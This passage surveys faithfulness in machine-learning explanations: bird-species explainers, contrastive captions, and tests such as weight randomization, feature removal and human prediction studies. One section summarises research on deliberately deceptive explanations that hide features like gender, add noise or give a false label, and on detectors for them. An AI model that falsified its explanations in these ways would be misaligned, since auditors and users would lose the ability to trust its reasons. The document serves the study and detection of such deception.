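The reward made the largest difference. It added 12 points of CIDEr to the version with both photograph and label, and about 10 to the version with the photograph alone. The fairest test of the photograph's contribution compares the full system with the definition system trained on the same reward. In that comparison, the photograph added 5 points of CIDEr and 3.5 of class similarity. Without the reward, adding the photograph raised CIDEr by only 0.9 points and lowered class similarity from 42.6 to 40.9, perhaps because the network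 drifted back towards generic description. With the reward, adding the label helped about as much as adding the photograph, and it improved the average class rank from 19.8 to 13.1.

The birdwatchers' rankings differed from the automatic scores. They put the version with the reward but no label last, below plain description, although its CIDEr score was 10 points higher. All three of the ranked versions that received the label did better than the two that did not. The full system came first, 0.14 ahead of the definition system. That lead is weak evidence, because the gap between two systems' average ranks would have a standard error of about 0.2 if the birdwatchers had ranked at random. The full system's lead of 0.44 over the last-placed version is stronger evidence.

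Hendricks and colleagues also gave crowdworkers a generated sentence and asked which of two photographs it went with. They counted a photograph as identified when four of five workers chose it. Workers identified 56% of 200 photographs from explanations and 52% from descriptions, a difference of eight photographs.

The sentence classifier recovered the species from 59% of the full system's sentences, compared with 22% of sentences that people wrote. Hendricks and colleagues call this an unfair measure because they had trained the system to score well with that same classifier. A system that receives the species label can also pass it on through stock phrases for that species, whether or not the photograph supports them, much as Kanehira and Harada's explainer did when they blanked out the picture.

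The system also wrote reasonable-sounding sentences for wrong labels. When the classifier called a Laysan Albatross a Cactus Wren, the explanation described a "brown and white spotted bird with a long pointed beak". Hendricks and colleagues found that explanations for such errors often mentioned features that the photographed bird shared with the predicted species.

None of these results measures faithfulness. The automatic scores compare generated sentences with human ones, and the birdwatchers judged which sentence best explained the species. Nobody altered a feature in the image, such as the colour of a bird's eye, to see whether the model's label changed.

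### Attributes that are not in the picture

A sentence about a Cardinal can mention a red beak just because most Cardinals have one. In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks and colleagues attribute this fault to strong class priors, meaning the explainer had learned which features a species usually has and could repeat them without using the image. They asked crowdworkers to check sentences from the 2016 explainer, and only 52% of the sentences had every phrase right.

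Their remedy, the phrase critic, chooses among the explainer's outputs without changing the explainer. The explainer generates 100 candidate sentences for a photograph, and grammatical rules split each sentence into phrases such as "red beak" and "black face". A grounding model, trained on general photographs to find the region a phrase refers to, then draws a box around the best match for each phrase and scores the match.

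These scores aren't comparable across phrases. A correct match for "yellow belly" may score far below a correct match for "yellow eye", because a belly has less definite edges. Another network, the critic, takes all the phrases, regions and scores for a sentence and outputs a single number for how well the sentence fits the image. The system discards candidates that the explainer rated too improbable, which removes ungrammatical ones such as "a long neck, long neck, and red beak". It then outputs the remaining sentence with the highest critic score.

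The critic had to learn from pairs of true and false sentences. Human sentences about other photographs made poor false examples, since they were often either wildly wrong or accidentally right. Hendricks and colleagues therefore altered true sentences, changing "yellow belly" to "yellow beak" or "red head" to "black head", and made ten false sentences for each photograph. For a true sentence with score S⁺ and a false one with score S⁻, the training loss is

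max(0, S⁻ − S⁺ + 1),

which is zero once the true sentence leads by at least 1.

On 2,000 test photographs, the share of sentences with every phrase correct rose from 52% to 62% (51% to 60% elsewhere in the paper). Picking sentences by the grounding model's average score, without the critic, gave 50%, so the grounding model alone did not help. Its scores once favored a sentence that described a bird as having both a white eye and a red eye.

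The share of individual phrases that were right rose only from 76.6% to 78.0%. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that the gain shows up in whole sentences because they trained the critic to compare whole sentences. The same pattern would appear if the critic gave higher scores to sentences with fewer phrases, because those sentences have fewer phrases that could be wrong. Nearly four in ten of the chosen sentences still contained a mistake.

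Boxes around eyes were the least accurate. They contained the eye's annotated position only 57% of the time, compared with 96% for beaks, so a sentence about a red eye is one of the harder ones to check. Nearby objects also caused errors, as when the critic accepted "red beak" for a black-beaked bird holding a red fruit.

The critic can also produce reasons against another label. For a photograph of a Crested Auklet, the system takes phrases that describe a similar-looking species, such as the Red-faced Cormorant, and finds the phrase that fits the photograph worst. It then outputs that the bird is not a Red-faced Cormorant because it does not have a long flat bill.

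### Learning from explanations that people wrote

Hendricks and colleagues had to train their explainer on descriptions in 2016 because no large collection of human explanations existed for the task. Park, Hendricks and colleagues collected two for *Multimodal Explanations* (2018). ACT-X covers 18,030 pictures of people doing 397 activities, such as mowing a lawn. Annotators knew the activity and completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because..." without naming the activity again. VQA-X has 41,817 explanations for answers to questions about pictures, such as whether a meal is healthy. They left out questions that a child under nine could answer, because answers such as "the banana is yellow" are hard to explain. For some of the pictures, annotators also outlined the region that best justified the answer.

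Both datasets record how people defend an answer they have been told is right. The annotators were not examining a model, so the datasets contain no information about how any model reached an answer.

Park and colleagues trained their pointing-and-justification model on this data. The model uses two attention maps, as in their earlier skiing example. An answering network uses the first map to choose an answer. An explaining network then takes the picture, the question and the answer, computes the second map, and passes the features selected by that map to an LSTM that generates the justification.

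Training on explanations helped a lot. On ACT-X, judges rated 38% of the model's explanations as at least as good as a human one, compared with 23% for the same model trained on descriptions and 17% for the 2016 system of Hendricks and colleagues. These comparisons used only pictures that the model had labelled correctly. But some of the fluency came from memorized sentences. Park and colleagues reported in the earlier *Attentive Explanations* that 30% of their model's VQA-X explanations were exact copies of training sentences, compared with under 1% for ACT-X, which has three explanations per picture rather than one.

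Park and colleagues compared the attention maps of the explaining and answering networks with regions that people had outlined. On ACT-X, the explaining network's map had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the human regions, and the answering network's map had one of 0.01. On VQA-X the figures were 0.34 and 0.22. They present this as a success because learning to write explanations taught the model to point at the evidence that people would choose. But on ACT-X the map that fed into the answer hardly matched the human regions, so as far as attention maps can be trusted, the model was pointing at good evidence that it had not relied on.

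They also tested whether the explanations helped people spot the model's errors. Participants saw the picture and the correct answer, with or without the explanation, but not the model's answer, and guessed whether the model had been right. On ACT-X, they guessed correctly 51.5% of the time without an explanation, which is about chance, and 80.5% of the time with one. On VQA-X, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 70%.

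This benefit is real, but it probably arises simply because the explaining network receives the model's answer and generates a justification for it. A sentence about a yoga mat therefore reveals that the answer was yoga, and a reader who knows that the picture shows manual labour can tell that the model was wrong.

The yoga example comes from *Attentive Explanations*, where the justification for "power yoga" said that the man was sitting on a yoga mat. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may have mistaken a rug for a yoga mat. But an explaining network that receives the answer "power yoga" is likely to write about yoga mats whatever led to the answer, so the sentence alone doesn't show whether the model made that mistake.

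### Captions that contrast two species

A birdwatcher who asks why a bird is a Rufous Hummingbird usually has another hummingbird in mind, and a long beak is then no answer. Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision*, built a system that takes a photograph, its species and a named rival, and describes what separates the two. It needs no contrastive training data. It reuses an ordinary captioning network that gives the probability p(s | c, I) of a sentence s for an image I and a species c, and searches for the sentence that maximises

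λ log p(s | c₁, I) + (1 − λ) log [ p(s | c₁, I) / p(s | c₂, I) ],

where c₁ is the actual species and c₂ is the rival. The ratio has the same form as the weight of evidence in the grebe example, but it applies to a whole sentence instead of one attribute. When λ is 1 the rival has no effect, and as λ falls the system increasingly prefers words that suit the species but not its rival.

The system searches for a caption word by word. An ordinary caption for a Black-throated Blue Warbler would begin with the white belly. If the rival is the Black-and-white Warbler, "white" is also probable for the rival, so the word's score drops and the system mentions the blue throat instead. The reasons change with the rival even when the photograph stays the same: the system described a Tennessee Warbler by its white eyebrow when the rival was a Mourning Warbler, and by its green colour when the rival was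 a Black-and-white Warbler. If λ is too low, the grammar breaks down and the output can contain strings like "green green green".

To test this, Vedantam and colleagues collected human contrasts for 3,161 combinations of photograph, species and rival. Workers saw the photograph beside six pictures of the rival and described the bird in a way that would distinguish it from the rival. On a version of CIDEr, the contrastive system scored 18.5 and an ordinary captioner scored 12.3. A version that knew both species but did not see the photograph scored 16.1, so on this measure knowing the rival helped more than seeing the photograph. That version also described a Green Kingfisher as having a red chest, which the bird in the photograph did not have.

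Adding the same search to Hendricks and colleagues' 2016 explainer raised its score from 20.4 to 21.5. The gain was probably smaller because training with the reward had already led that explainer to mention distinctive features. But the reward only favours features that distinguish a species from birds in general, and these may not distinguish it from a specific alternative species.

The method can't find a difference that people never described. If the human captions for two species are the same, the ratio is close to 1 for every sentence. Vedantam and colleagues say they want their captions to teach people the difference between species that are easy to confuse, not to rationalise a classifier's decision.

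### Why a true sentence can still give the wrong reason

The phrase critic makes sentences more accurate, and contrastive search makes them more specific. Neither makes them more faithful, and the notation from the two-classifier argument shows why. Suppose an explainer proposes a set S of sentences for an image x, and a checker gives each sentence s a score v(s, x) for how well it fits the image. The explanation is then

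e = argmax v(s, x), over all s in S.

v does not depend on the classifier. If the candidates depend only on the image and the label, so does the selected sentence, and the eye classifier and the water classifier still receive the same one. In the system of Hendricks and colleagues, the candidates also depend on h(x), but checking them does not change how much of the classifier the explanation depends on. A perfect checker would guarantee that the grebe has a red eye if the sentence mentions one, but the water classifier would still have ignored the eye.

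Ruling out attributes that are absent from the image often rules out false reasons, because a classifier can only respond to what is in the image. If nothing in the picture resembles a red belly, a red belly is very unlikely to have produced the label. But the check can also reject the real reason when the classifier mistakes one thing for another. Suppose a classifier labels a black-beaked bird "Cardinal" because its internal features treat a red fruit as a red beak. The faithful explanation is "because it has a red beak", which is false of the bird. A good checker would reject that sentence in favour of one that is true of the bird, and the user would lose the one clue to what went wrong.

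The contrastive system has the same limitation, even if it uses the classifier's second choice as the class for contrast, because its words still come from a captioning network that learned how people describe birds.

### Image explanations in 2025 and 2026

Few developers would now train a pair of LSTMs for this. They are more likely to ask a general multimodal model, which accepts pictures and text, or to have a language model summarise what experts have written. Some researchers still try to explain the vision model itself in text, as in *TextCAM* (2025).

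The nature-recording platform iNaturalist has wanted an explainer for much the same purpose as Hendricks and colleagues. iNaturalist has written that its specialised classifier, which suggests species for users' photographs, is very good at naming the species but not at explaining its suggestions. In June 2025 it announced a $1.5 million grant from Google's philanthropic arm to offer users "a why as well". According to Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant*, many users objected, partly because they expected a generative model to invent identification advice.

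iNaturalist (2025) released a more modest demo that December. The team started with about 1.27 million comments by 32 people, discarded short ones, and kept species with at least 50 comments from at least three people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then condensed the comments for 150 species into identification tips, with links to the originals. The classifier was not used to write the tips. They are what Hendricks and colleagues called definitions, because everyone who looks up a species gets the same tips, whatever they photographed.

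Like definitions, they may also not fit every member of a species. One contributor, who mostly identifies garter snakes on the Californian coast, found that some of their comments about red heads did not apply to the same species elsewhere in North America. In the discussion thread *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist's Community Expertise*, another user complained that the summaries were misleading in subtle ways that only someone who already knew the species could spot.

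Other recent systems use a single model for both the label and the reasons. *MAviS* (2026) introduced an assistant that answers questions about more than 1,000 bird species from pictures, sound and text. *DiVE-k* (2025) has a model list its most likely candidates and then reason about the attributes that separate them, an approach related to contrastive captioning. In one example, an older method chose Great Crested Flycatcher and gave generic reasons, while *DiVE-k* compared the candidates and correctly chose Least Flycatcher. These reasons could influence the answer because they come before it, unlike those in the 2016 design, which came after the answer.

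Training can improve a model's reasoning text without improving its vision. *Fine-R1* (2026) trained a multimodal model to reason step by step before naming a fine-grained category, such as a bird species, and its accuracy improved. In tests, its image features were almost the same as the original model's, so the researchers concluded that training had mainly made it better at using what it already knew about the categories.

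There is still a practical reason to keep the classifier and the explainer separate. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) found that general models do not outperform specialised ones at telling similar categories apart. A builder who wants both accurate labels and fluent reasons may therefore pair a specialised classifier with a general model that explains its labels. This is the same arrangement as in 2016. The general model writes far better than the 2016 explainer, but it may have even less information about the classifier, since it might receive only the photograph and the label.

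General models have also struggled to explain why they can't identify a bird. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) collected photographs that experts could not identify to species, along with the reason, such as a hidden wing or the need to hear the song. The multimodal models tested often gave the wrong reason even when they rightly declined to answer. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning could raise the share of refusals from 3% to 23%. On photographs that people could identify, GPT-5 named the right species 10% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 13%, choosing among thousands of species without a list of options. Newer models have since replaced both, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date.

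Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *VIGOR*, come closer to asking what a model relied on. They distinguish finding which image regions a model used from linking its words to regions afterwards, as the phrase critic does. Earlier work tended to conflate the two. They class VQA-X among the datasets that test whether explanations are plausible or match human attention. Their benchmark has 1,000 images with marked regions for concepts such as colours, textures, objects and actions. For each concept a model mentions, they use the model's internals to estimate which part of the image it drew on, then check whether that part shows the concept.

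The best of 26 openly available models pointed to the right region 39% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing. Some misses may come from errors in the estimates, since attention maps and similar tools may misidentify what a model uses. Even a high score would not show that an explanation gives the reason for the model's answer. The model could use the bird's eye when it writes "red eye" but have chosen "Western Grebe" because of the water.

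## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

A researcher can test whether the bird's eye or the water led a classifier to output "Western Grebe" by changing one of the classifier, the photograph or the training data and checking whether the output or the explanation changes. The researcher can also ask people to use the explanation to predict the classifier's output on new inputs. These tests can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but none can prove that it is faithful, because an explanation can pass for other reasons.

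### Changing the classifier

One way to test an explainer, based on the two-classifier argument, is to swap the classifier, keep the photograph and label the same, and compare the explanations. If the explanation stays the same, it does not depend on anything that differs between the classifiers. We know without running the test that an explainer that uses only the photograph and label will fail, because its inputs don't change.

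Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a version that needs no second trained classifier. They tested saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a network's output. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from last to first, and compared the highlighting before and after. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so the highlighting should change a lot. With a popular method called Guided Backpropagation, it hardly changed even after they randomized every layer. The result looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

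In a second check, researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network on them. The network memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but could only guess on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, which could easily pass for a sensible explanation. Only two of the methods tested fully passed both checks, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023).

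A method that fails the randomization test can't be used to find out what a network has learned. Passing shows much less, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it the bare minimum. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues proved that random noise gets nearly the best possible score, because two independent patterns of noise have little in common. They also blurred the regions that each method highlighted and measured the effect on the network's output. Guided Backpropagation did better on this measure than several methods that score higher on the randomization test.

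Explanations from before and after randomization can also be similar for legitimate reasons. If a network's lower layers do not respond to grass, its upper layers cannot use the grass, so a faithful explanation should leave it out before and after someone randomizes the upper layers. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet, a type of network in which signals can bypass some layers, and found that the class scores still correlated with the original ones. It therefore makes sense to check how much the model's output has changed before expecting a different explanation.

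To test a written explanation by randomizing the model's weights, the tester also has to hold the label fixed, because a new label alone may change the explanation. Hendricks and colleagues' 2016 system would fail this test if someone randomized only the classifier's final layer. Its sentence generator never receives that layer's weights, so with the label fixed, the explanation would stay the same.

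Random networks are an extreme comparison, since a user is more likely to be choosing between several good models. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and 85 to predict the quality of red wines. They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best model's, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wines. They used two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, to find each model's most important feature for each prediction.

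LIME named different top features for two models in only 3% of comparisons on houses and under 1% on wines. SHAP did so in 10% on houses and 12% on wines. When the top features differ, each model should react more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does. SHAP's explanations failed this test in 76% of those cases on houses and 66% on wines, so most of the differences it reported between models did not match differences in how the models behaved. LIME's uniform results are harder to interpret, because LIME may miss real differences or the models may depend on the same feature. Spieker and colleagues leave this open.

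### Removing the cited evidence

The tester can also keep the classifier and change the input. Let R be the evidence that an explanation cites, and let s be the probability that the classifier gives to its original label. DeYoung and colleagues defined two measures for text classifiers in their ERASER benchmark of 2020, and both are now standard:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

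Comprehensiveness is how far the probability falls when the tester removes the cited evidence, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the tester removes everything else, so a low value is good, despite the name. For the earlier classifier that relied on water, citing the eye and neck gives a comprehensiveness of 0.03 and a sufficiency of 0.71, while citing the water gives a comprehensiveness of 0.71 and a sufficiency of 0.03.

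*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* counts label changes instead of measuring changes in probability. This is easier to interpret, but it misses a drop in probability from 0.98 to 0.60 if the label stays the same.

The two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier starts from a probability of 0.2 for "Western Grebe", adds 0.4 if the bird has a red eye, a low black cap, or both, and adds 0.3 for a white neck. The photograph shows all three, so the probability is 0.9. One explanation cites the eye and another the neck.

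| Cited evidence | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red eye | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| White neck | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The eye scores highest on sufficiency because it contributes the most by itself, but it scores zero on comprehensiveness because the cap is enough to sustain the prediction when the eye is removed.

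Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts don't come from measurement error. A reader can take "because it has a red eye" to mean that the label depended on the eye, or that the eye was enough for the label, and these are different statements about the classifier. They compare eight published measures and sort them into three groups. Some test whether the output depends on the cited features, and others test whether those features are enough to support it. The third group applies to explanations that give each feature a numerical score, and tests whether the scores predict how much the output will change. One measure in that group, infidelity, is

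𝔼[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²],

where φ is the list of scores and I is a random change to the input. It is zero if the scores predict every change exactly.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on what people will use the explanation for. US lenders who refuse credit must give the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors they actually considered. Official guidance lets lenders find these reasons in more than one way, such as by looking for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. A procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo instead compares the applicant with one approved reference profile. The methods could give different reasons for the same refusal, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law settles only some of these choices.

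With photographs, a more basic problem is finding the feature to remove. Hendricks and colleagues' grounding model located eyes less accurately than any other part, so when an explanation mentions a red eye, a bad score might mean only that the tester covered the wrong patch.

### Masked inputs and the training data

The main objection to these measures is that they give the model inputs unlike any it trained on. If a tester covers the grebe's eye with a grey square, the probability may fall either because the eye is hidden or because the classifier was never trained on images of birds with grey squares over their heads.

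Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this common version of the objection is not quite right, because for one particular trained model, the replacement certainly caused the fall. Their concern is that training never taught the model how to treat such inputs, so the size of the fall depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights. They imagine a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves only a placeholder that never appeared in training, so every importance score depends on an output that no data shaped. But people who read "this word was important" expect to learn about something the model picked up from data.

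Hase and colleagues' remedy is to include masked inputs in training. For each training text, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets, and the models became much more robust to missing words. The drop in accuracy seems acceptable for someone building a new model. But the method doesn't help an auditor who has to test a finished model, because the retrained model may rely on different evidence. Hase and colleagues also don't guarantee that the method entirely removes the effect of the random starting weights.

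Another remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the features that an explanation method ranks highest from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. The new model is therefore tested on the same kind of incomplete inputs it was trained on. But ROAR gives one score for a large set of explanations, so it can't be used to evaluate a single one. The new model can also rely on evidence that the original didn't use. If the red eye and the black cap both identify a grebe, accuracy may stay high without the eye even though the original classifier used only the eye. A third approach, EVAL-X, scores explanations with a separate model trained on masked inputs, which also may not rely on the same evidence as the model under test.

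Gentler edits keep inputs more realistic. Binder and colleagues blurred patches instead of blanking them out. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words and found some less disruptive than others, though none helped as much as training on masked inputs. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, leave the cited features alone, add slight random noise to the others, and measure how far the predicted probability moves. The noisy inputs stay close to real ones, but the test covers only small changes. A classifier's label might stay the same after a few ripples are added, yet change if the water disappeared. A real photograph of a grebe on land would avoid artificial edits, but such photographs are scarce, and the bird's pose and the lighting would probably differ too.

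Explanations have done rather badly on these tests. Hase and colleagues gave several methods the same amount of computation, and only their own new search method consistently beat a random search for important words. In Spieker and colleagues' experiments, 26% to 33% of the features that LIME and SHAP rated as nearly irrelevant still noticeably changed the prediction or the explanation when altered. It's hard to know how much of this is due to the explanations and how much to the tests. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that one removal-based score for language models ranked faithful reasoning below unfaithful reasoning more often than not.

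### Models that rely on a known reason

All these tests would be easier to judge if researchers already knew what the model relied on. They can arrange this by planting a shortcut, such as a small white dot in the corner of every Western Grebe photograph in the training set and no other photograph. Before testing any explanation, they need to confirm that the classifier uses the dot. Adding the dot to a photograph of a loon should change the label to "Western Grebe", and removing it from a photograph of a grebe should often change the label to another bird.

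An explanation that cites the red eye and omits the dot is wrong about this classifier. One that cites the dot may do so only because the dot is visible. A second classifier, trained on photographs without dots, serves as a control. Given the same dotted photograph, the explainer should mention the dot for the first classifier but not for the second. An explainer that learned its phrases from people's descriptions of birds would almost certainly fail, because people describing a bird don't mention a dot in the corner of the picture.

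Success on this test would still be limited evidence, because a dot that decides the label by itself is about the easiest reason to report, while an ordinary classifier may combine hundreds of weak cues.

Simple models offer a known answer without any planting. Dai and colleagues used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If ω is the list of the model's weights and w is the list of importance scores in the explanation, their ground truth fidelity is

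|top(k, w) ∩ top(k, ω)| / k,

the share of the explanation's k most important features that are also among the k largest weights. They set k to 5. One weakness is that a weight applies to every case. A classifier may give water a large weight, but water contributes nothing to its score for a photograph without any, and an explanation that rightly left water out would lose marks.

Dai and colleagues mainly tested whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people. They applied six explanation methods to data about credit, school performance and rearrest, and compared the results by sex or race. Of 162 comparisons, which also covered qualities such as stability, 30 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about eight. In the noise test, 11 of 36 comparisons showed one. A tester who reports only a good average can therefore miss that explanations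 are worse for one group.

### Asking people to predict the model

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether people who have read it can predict what the model will do. Participants study several photographs with the classifier's labels and explanations. They then predict the classifier's labels for altered versions in which the eye has been recoloured or the water replaced. A comparison group does the same after seeing only the photographs and labels. If the first group predicts better, the explanations helped them understand the classifier.

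The test needs altered photographs because participants can do well on ordinary ones by recognising the bird, and an explanation of the same photograph tends to give away the label, as Park and colleagues' yoga mat did. An alteration can remove one possible reason for the label while keeping another. Participants who read "because it has a red eye" should expect the label to stay the same when the water is removed. They will be right if the classifier uses the eye and wrong if it uses the water, and in the second case they may do worse than people who had no explanation.

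If the classifier is usually right, people could also get better at predicting its output by learning about birds, so the test should include many cases that the classifier gets wrong. A lack of improvement is also ambiguous, because the explanation may be faithful but confusing.

*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) describes two related experiments that show how much the results depend on the question people answer. The experiments used classifiers for Amazon reviews and for abstracts of scientific papers, and nine explanation methods, two of which picked text at random. In one experiment, participants saw only the three pieces of text that a method rated most important and guessed the label. A confident correct answer scored 1 and a confident wrong one −1. LIME averaged 0.69 on reviews and 0.70 on abstracts, compared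 with 0.06 and 0.07 for random words.

In the other experiment, participants compared two classifiers that had given the same text the same label. The researchers had made one worse by stopping its training early or training it on a few narrow subtopics. Participants saw the text that a method highlighted for each classifier and chose the classifier that seemed more reasonable. LIME averaged −0.02 on reviews and 0.03 on abstracts, where guessing would score 0. No method did significantly better than random highlighting on reviews. The best result on abstracts was 0.24, which LRP, a method that traces the output back through the network, achieved only when both classifiers had the right label.

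LIME's highlights conveyed the label very well but barely helped participants tell which classifier had produced it. The second task was harder, though, and "more reasonable" is a loose criterion. Participants also tended to prefer whichever classifier had more highlighted text.

### Decision fidelity and explanation fidelity

The same gap appears in two formulas from Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*. They define decision fidelity as

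f_D(X) = −L(g(X, H(X)), Y),

where X is the input, H(X) is the explanation, Y is the model's decision, g is a classifier that tries to recover the decision from the input and explanation, and L is 0 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. Explanation fidelity is

f_O(X) = 1 − ‖H\*(X) − H(X)‖ / ‖H\*(X)‖,

where H\* is a reference explanation from a method that the user trusts. Both explanations are lists of relevance scores, and the formula compares them feature by feature.

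An explanation can have perfect decision fidelity and terrible explanation fidelity. Suppose the reference gives the water a relevance of 0.8 and the red eye 0.2, and a dishonest explainer always divides the first number by four and multiplies the second by four. The user gets 0.2 for the water and 0.8 for the eye. If size means the sum of absolute values, explanation fidelity is 1 − 1.2/1 = −0.2. Decision fidelity is still at its maximum, because g can learn to undo the arithmetic and recover every decision. Omission can have the same effect. If an applicant's qualifications would have been enough for a job offer, g can still recover the decision from an explanation that lists them and hides the influence of gender.

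The classifier g also receives the input, so it may not need the explanation. Schneider and colleagues found that such classifiers sometimes ignored the relevance scores, and they had to redesign the classifier to make it use them.

Explanation fidelity is closer to faithfulness, but it can be no better than its reference. The reference here was Grad-CAM, which passed the randomization checks, but Binder and colleagues showed that passing them is a weak reason to trust a method.

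Schneider and colleagues created misleading explanations by altering the relevance scores that Grad-CAM gave to words in film reviews and scientific abstracts. They omitted evidence by setting the scores of chosen words to zero, as a company might to hide its use of gender or race. They added noise by multiplying each score by 1 + r, with r drawn at random between −k and k, as a company might to stop competitors from reconstructing its model. They also lied about the label, reporting the opposite one with the evidence that best supported it.

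They tested only this last kind of deception on people. After removing careless answers, they had ratings from 140 participants, who judged on a scale from 1 to 5 whether the displayed labels of film reviews were correct. The average was 3.74 for the model's real labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, even though participants could read the reviews. A false reason for a true label is presumably harder to spot, because reading the review can't show whether the model used that reason.

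Software did better. Detectors trained on labelled examples of honest and deceptive explanations were right more than 90% of the time once the distortion was large enough. With very slight distortions they rarely passed 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Schneider and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labelled examples. They trained 35 networks to imitate the suspect model's decisions, explained those networks with Grad-CAM, and checked whether the suspect explanations were outliers. This reliably caught even small omissions, but it caught noise in every case only once scores could be off by up to 80% (k = 0.8).

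Schneider and colleagues proved that some deception is undetectable from decisions and explanations alone. If a system always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, and gives matching reasons, nobody who lacks independent knowledge of cats and dogs can detect the lie. An auditor can prove that an explanation omits a feature by finding two inputs that differ only in that feature and receive different decisions, as in the removal test. Auditors who can choose the inputs can search for such pairs, and Schneider and colleagues recommend that the law give auditors access to the model.

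### What a close imitation can miss

Surrogate models face a similar problem with the word "fidelity". Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures how well a linear surrogate g imitates a network f with the linearity score

λ(f) = 1 − 𝔼[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)).

The score is the share of the variation in a network's outputs that the best linear imitation reproduces. A score of 1 means perfect imitation. For a network that had learned the wavy curve x·sin(x), the score was about zero, as it should be.

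One surrogate copied most of the behaviour of a network that predicts medical insurance costs, but lost the part that made the network better than a simple formula. The network's linearity score was 0.92, which suggests that the surrogate explains nearly everything the network does. However, the network accounted for 87% of the variation in actual costs and an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data accounted for 78%, while the surrogate accounted for only 67%. A user therefore couldn't learn from the surrogate why the insurer needs a neural network.

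The first half of this finding is plausible, since the part that the surrogate misses could easily account for a gain of nine percentage points. The gap between the two linear models is more suspicious. If both fits were exact on the data Eshbaugh used to score them, the figures would imply that a simple linear correction could raise the network from 87% to 98%. That improvement seems too large for medical bills, so the fitting procedure or the split between training and test data may explain some of the gap.

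Eshbaugh also trained a network on Californian house prices, using only districts in the middle 80% of incomes. The linearity score was about 0.65 both for these districts and for the richest 10%. The surrogate predicted prices worse than the network did in the middle-income districts, but better in the richest ones. Because the surrogate imitated the network equally well in both groups, the score did not show that the network was less reliable in the richest districts.

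### A benchmark for written explanations

Most of these tests assume that an explanation is a set of features or a list of scores. In *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, Ambsdorf (2022) adapted some of them to explanations written as sentences. The tested system, e-UG, uses one network to answer a question about a picture and another to write the explanation. The second network receives the first network's internal features, along with the question and answer as text.

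Ambsdorf used Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each part of the picture and each word of the question contributed to the answer and to the explanation. The main measure, attribution similarity, is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of contributions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning no relation. In one example, the system answered "tennis" and wrote that the people were holding rackets. The answer depended mainly on the people and the net, while the explanation depended mainly on the rackets. The other two measures, versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, measure how the probability of the answer changes after removing the parts of the input that mattered most to the explanation, or after keeping only those parts.

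All three compare what the two networks used, without checking the content of the explanation. One explanation with a similarity of 0.97 for the picture mentioned snow, although neither network had relied much on the snowy part of the scene. Ambsdorf suggests that the explaining network had simply learned to associate snowboards with snow.

The most useful part of the study compares versions of e-UG. Ambsdorf expected the explanations to be more faithful when the explaining network had only the answering network's features to work from, and less faithful when it had no access to them. On a dataset where the system judges whether a sentence fits a picture, attribution similarity for the text rose as expected from 0.52 to 0.65 with the features alone, and fell to 0.45 without them. On VQA-X, the set of questions about pictures that Park and colleagues collected, the version without the features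 scored 0.60, contrary to the expectation that it would score lower than the version with only the features, which scored 0.49.

Cutting off the features barely changed the sentences' scores on automatic measures. On METEOR, which compares a sentence with human explanations, the cut-off version and the full system both scored 19.2 on the first dataset. On VQA-X, the cut-off version scored 21.6 and the full system 20.6. But the cut-off version invented things, such as when it was given a picture of someone on a horse and wrote that a person can't be at a diner and at a restaurant at the same time.

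The three measures also hardly correlated with each other, and the cut-off version had the best sufficiency score for text on both datasets. A likely reason is that the same few words in a question matter both for answering it and for writing a plausible explanation, so two unconnected networks can rely on the same words. Replacing the answering network would expose the lack of connection.

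## Building explanations that depend on the model's computation

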